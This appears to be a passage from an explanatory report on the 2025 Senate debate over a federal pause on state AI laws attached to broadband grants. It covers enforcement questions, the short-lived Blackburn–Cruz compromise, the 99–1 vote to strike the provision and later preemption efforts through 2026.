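The institute's second objection, about who could enforce the pause, would have remained even if the condition had been limited to $500 million. Subsection (q) barred the states it covered from enforcing their AI laws. It did not leave enforcement of the pause to the Commerce Department, and nothing in the BEAD statute made the loss of a grant the only penalty.

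Bullock and Arnold compared the wording with the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airline prices, routes and services. Courts have let private parties sue to block state laws that the act overrides, and the institute cited the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*. Bullock and Arnold thought private parties could probably enforce the AI pause in the same way.

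If Utah had accepted its $3.5 million, an AI company that expected the state to sue it under the disclosure law could have asked a federal court to declare that Utah could not enforce the law. If Utah had sued first, the company could have raised the pause as a defense and asked the court to dismiss the case. Utah would have faced both risks even if Lutnick had never penalized it.

Arnold and Bullock accepted that a promise not to enforce AI laws could be a valid term of a grant, and that the government could withdraw the grant if a state broke the promise. They argued that exposing the state to lawsuits by companies was different. The companies are not parties to the grant, they might sue long after the state had taken the money, and a victory for them would block a state law without changing what the Treasury paid. The institute proposed making withdrawal or denial of the new funding the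 only way to enforce the pause.

Past advice on terms and conditions requires that the lawsuits be necessary to determine how the government distributed the $500 million. A state worried about lawsuits could decline the money, but that option would show only that a state accepting it had consented to the risk, not that the lawsuits were necessary.

MacDonough does not appear to have advised on this objection. Arnold and Bullock believed on June 26 that she had not, and Democrats described the advice announced the next day as concerning only the money. The Blackburn–Cruz text did not include the institute's solution. The Senate removed the whole provision on July 1, so the presiding officer never had to rule on whether a company's right to sue could be a condition of a broadband grant.

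## The failed compromise and the 99–1 vote

MacDonough cleared the AI provision for the second time on June 27, removing the threat of a 60-vote point of order. Opponents could still strike the provision with an ordinary amendment, which needed only a simple majority. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats, so four Republicans would give them 51 votes.

That day The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republicans among the provision's firmest opponents: Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rand Paul of Kentucky. Most Democrats appeared ready to vote with them. Cruz's best chance to save the provision was to win over one of the four.

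### The Republican opponents

On June 6, the day after Cruz released his first draft, Roll Call reported that Hawley was planning an amendment with Democrats to remove the moratorium. "I thought we were the party of individual rights," Hawley told NOTUS, arguing that states should be free to protect people's personal data and artists' work.

Paul objected to the moratorium as federal overreach that would hinder state experiments with AI regulation, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Later in 2025, IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules* listed Johnson among the Republicans who wanted states to write their own AI laws.

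Blackburn wanted to protect laws on child sexual abuse material and laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act from the moratorium. The ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry championed, restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On June 18 she held a press briefing with Cantwell and the attorneys general of their two states, one Republican and one Democrat. A week later, PYMNTS (2025) reported, she joined Hawley and Paul in a letter asking Thune to drop the provision.

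Cruz could meet Blackburn's objection by exempting the laws she cared about. He had much less to offer Paul, who objected to the federal government overriding the states at all. John Cornyn, the other senator from Texas, worried about what would happen to his state's new AI law, but he also doubted that Congress could write rules that kept up with the technology.

### The case for a pause

Supporters wanted to prevent a "patchwork" of state laws. A company that offers one AI model nationwide may have to meet different disclosure, testing and liability rules in each state. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation."

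The argument is strongest for small firms because much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed, and a large company can spread it over more customers than a startup can. In statements Cruz's staff collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, described firms trying to follow many state laws on a "paper-thin budget." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also expected small businesses to suffer most. The National Retail Federation wanted a pause to give Congress time to set national standards.

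Supporters also pointed to China. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told the Tribune that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the United States down.

By late June, however, the provision was poorly suited to ending the patchwork of state laws. The House ban would have applied everywhere, but the Senate pause applied only to states that accepted some of the $500 million. California and Colorado, which the conservative Club for Growth accused of wanting to "regulate AI to death," could have refused the money and kept their laws. Companies might then have faced a new division between states that had paused their laws and those that had not. To satisfy the Byrd rule, Cruz had given up much of what his supporters wanted without winning over the people who objected to any pause.

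### Governors, attorneys general and parents

On June 27, seventeen Republican governors sent Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson a letter asking them to remove the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the effort. According to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025), the governors endorsed the budget bill as a whole and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance," but could not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens. These endorsements made it hard to dismiss them as opponents of the president or of the industry. The governors of Tennessee and Missouri, the home states of Blackburn and Hawley, signed the letter.

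In May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress to oppose the House version. In the letter, which StateScoop quoted, they complained that the bill did not propose "any regulatory scheme to replace or supplement" state laws. Congress often replaces the state laws it preempts with a federal rule. The moratorium would have stopped enforcement of state laws without providing one, so even a senator who favored national AI rules had a reason to oppose it.

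Parents whose children had died after online harms made the same complaint. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, has sued the maker of an AI chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She warned that companies would get "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

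Cruz's committee answered that the pause would not affect states' technology-neutral laws, including laws on privacy and child safety online. Blackburn was not satisfied and negotiated new wording.

### The Blackburn–Cruz deal

Blackburn announced an agreement with Cruz on the night of Sunday, June 29. The Congressional Record (2025) prints its text as amendment 2602. The agreement cut the pause from ten years to five and applied it only to states that took some of the new $500 million.

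The deal also loosened the exemptions. To be exempt under the House text, a state law had to meet three requirements, including that its main purpose was to clear the way for AI. The deal changed one "and" to "or," so a state could keep enforcing a law that either promoted AI or put no substantive requirement on AI except through federal law or a "generally applicable" law. Any fees still had to be reasonable and treat AI like comparable systems. An ordinary consumer protection statute, which would have failed the House test, could qualify under the deal.

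The amendment's examples of generally applicable laws covered deceptive business practices, children's safety online, child sexual abuse material, and people's rights over their name, image, voice and likeness. The amendment also mentioned common law, the judge-made rules behind many private lawsuits. But these laws had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden," a phrase the amendment did not define.

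The ELVIS Act shows the difficulty. Tennessee wrote it in response to AI voice copying, so it burdens AI systems more than other software. A company could have argued that the burden was disproportionate, or that a law aimed at AI was not generally applicable. Tennessee could have replied that Congress must have meant to save such laws because it had listed the protection of a person's voice as an example. The state might well have won, but probably only after a lawsuit.

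Reason reported opposing views from two policy groups. The Institute for Law & AI warned that the burden test would produce litigation and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thought the wider exemption made those laws more likely to survive. They may have been comparing the deal with different alternatives. The ELVIS Act would have been safer under the deal than under the House ban, and safest with no moratorium. Since opponents had a realistic chance of striking the whole provision, Blackburn had good reason to compare the deal with no moratorium.

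### Cantwell's objections

Cantwell attacked the deal as "Section 230 on steroids" in the Senate Commerce Committee release *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. Section 230 is the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. She argued that social media companies would claim that any child safety law placed an undue burden on their algorithms, and that states, school districts and parents would then have to prove that it did not.

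The amendment did not specify who had to prove what, so this part of her argument was a prediction about the courts. Her warning was more convincing for suits brought by state attorneys general, which the pause plainly covered because it barred states and localities from enforcing their laws. It was less convincing for private suits, such as a family suing TikTok, because the plaintiff is not a state. Still, the drafters' decision to exempt common law suggests they thought private suits might otherwise be at risk.

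Cantwell's best example was robocalls. Arkansas has banned automated telemarketing calls since 1981. Its law treats automatic dialers differently from people who dial by hand, so it is arguably not generally applicable, and she thought the amendment's broad definitions would cover the dialers.

According to Broadband Breakfast, she also repeated her claim that Commerce Secretary Lutnick could use his power over broadband plans to force states to take the new money, and Cruz's office again denied it. She thought unallocated and deobligated money was especially at risk because Lutnick had recently revoked approvals for uses of BEAD funds other than building networks.

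### How the deal collapsed

On Monday afternoon the deal seemed to be working. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* described Republicans as closer to keeping a modified pause, and Cruz later said that Trump had called the agreement "terrific." But advocacy groups kept pressing senators to remove the provision. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* included objections from the Writers Guild of America East and the United Church of Christ's media ministry, among others.

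Blackburn withdrew from the deal that night. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that it lasted less than 24 hours. In a statement to MeriTalk, Blackburn said the wording was not acceptable to "those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives." She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law.

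Cruz blamed "outside interests." On the Senate floor he listed China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "transgender groups," among others. Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him. Blackburn, who spoke next, said she regretted not finding a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general. Her account fits the record better, because the governor of her state had signed the letter three days earlier.

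Cruz also said the deal "would have passed easily," which seems doubtful. With Blackburn on his side, the 47 Democrats and the other three Republicans would have had 50 votes. An amendment to strike fails on a tie, and Vice President JD Vance could have broken a tie in favor of the compromise. But Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, lists a fifth Republican, Susan Collins of Maine, as a sponsor of the amendment to strike. If she would have opposed the deal too, Cruz needed to win over another senator.

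### The vote on July 1

The Senate reached the provision after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during the vote-a-rama, the long series of amendment votes that ends debate on a reconciliation bill. Cruz called up the compromise, gave his account of why it had failed, and withdrew it. He said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment striking the provision. A voice vote would have left no record of how each senator voted.

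Blackburn asked for a roll call instead. She and Cantwell offered an amendment that read "Strike section 40012," which removed both the pause and the $500 million. Inside Privacy names Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Collins as the other sponsors. In her speech, Blackburn said Congress had failed to pass bills on online privacy and AI copies of performers, but states had passed them.

The Senate agreed to the amendment by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote to keep it. He did not speak in the short debate.

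Later that day the Senate passed the budget bill by 51 votes to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. The House agreed to the Senate's version by 218 to 214 on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who said she had not noticed the moratorium when she first voted for the bill, had threatened to vote no if the bill returned to the House with the moratorium included.

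### Why opponents did not use a point of order

Removing the provision through a point of order would have been much harder. Because MacDonough had cleared the provision, opponents would almost certainly have lost the ruling and needed 60 votes to overturn it, which meant 13 Republicans instead of four. Those Republicans would also have had to reject the parliamentarian's advice in order to defeat part of their own party's bill.

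Senators could vote to strike the pause without deciding whether it was budgetary. Paul could do so because he disliked federal overreach, and Blackburn because she wanted to protect musicians and children. Neither had to take a position on whether the pause's budgetary effects were "merely incidental" or on how much of the $42.45 billion was at stake.

### What the 99 votes measured

Opposition to preemption was much weaker than the 99–1 margin suggests. By the time senators voted, Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and recommended striking the provision, so a senator who wanted to override state AI laws had nothing to gain from voting to keep it. Moreno, who had defended preemption in May, voted to strike it, and so did Thune.

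Some senators voted to strike the moratorium because they objected to any federal limit on state AI laws, while others wanted federal rules first. Blackburn's statement left room for preemption once Congress had legislated. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said the result would help senators work on "a new federal framework." Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep seeking preemption.

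Nobody knows how many senators would have voted to strike the moratorium if the deal had held. Judging by their public positions, the number would probably have been close to 50.

### Attempts since the vote

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defense bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Trump called for "one Federal Standard." But Congress left the ban out of the bill.

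On December 11, Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for BEAD money not needed for building networks. Six months later, the Associated Press found no sign that the administration had withheld any funds, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). The Justice Department did sue over Colorado's AI law, which the state replaced with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court ruled.

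In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stronger protections.

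None of this had become law by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's main attempts at preemption without mentioning a reconciliation provision. As an ordinary bill, the FRONTIER Act would need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate.
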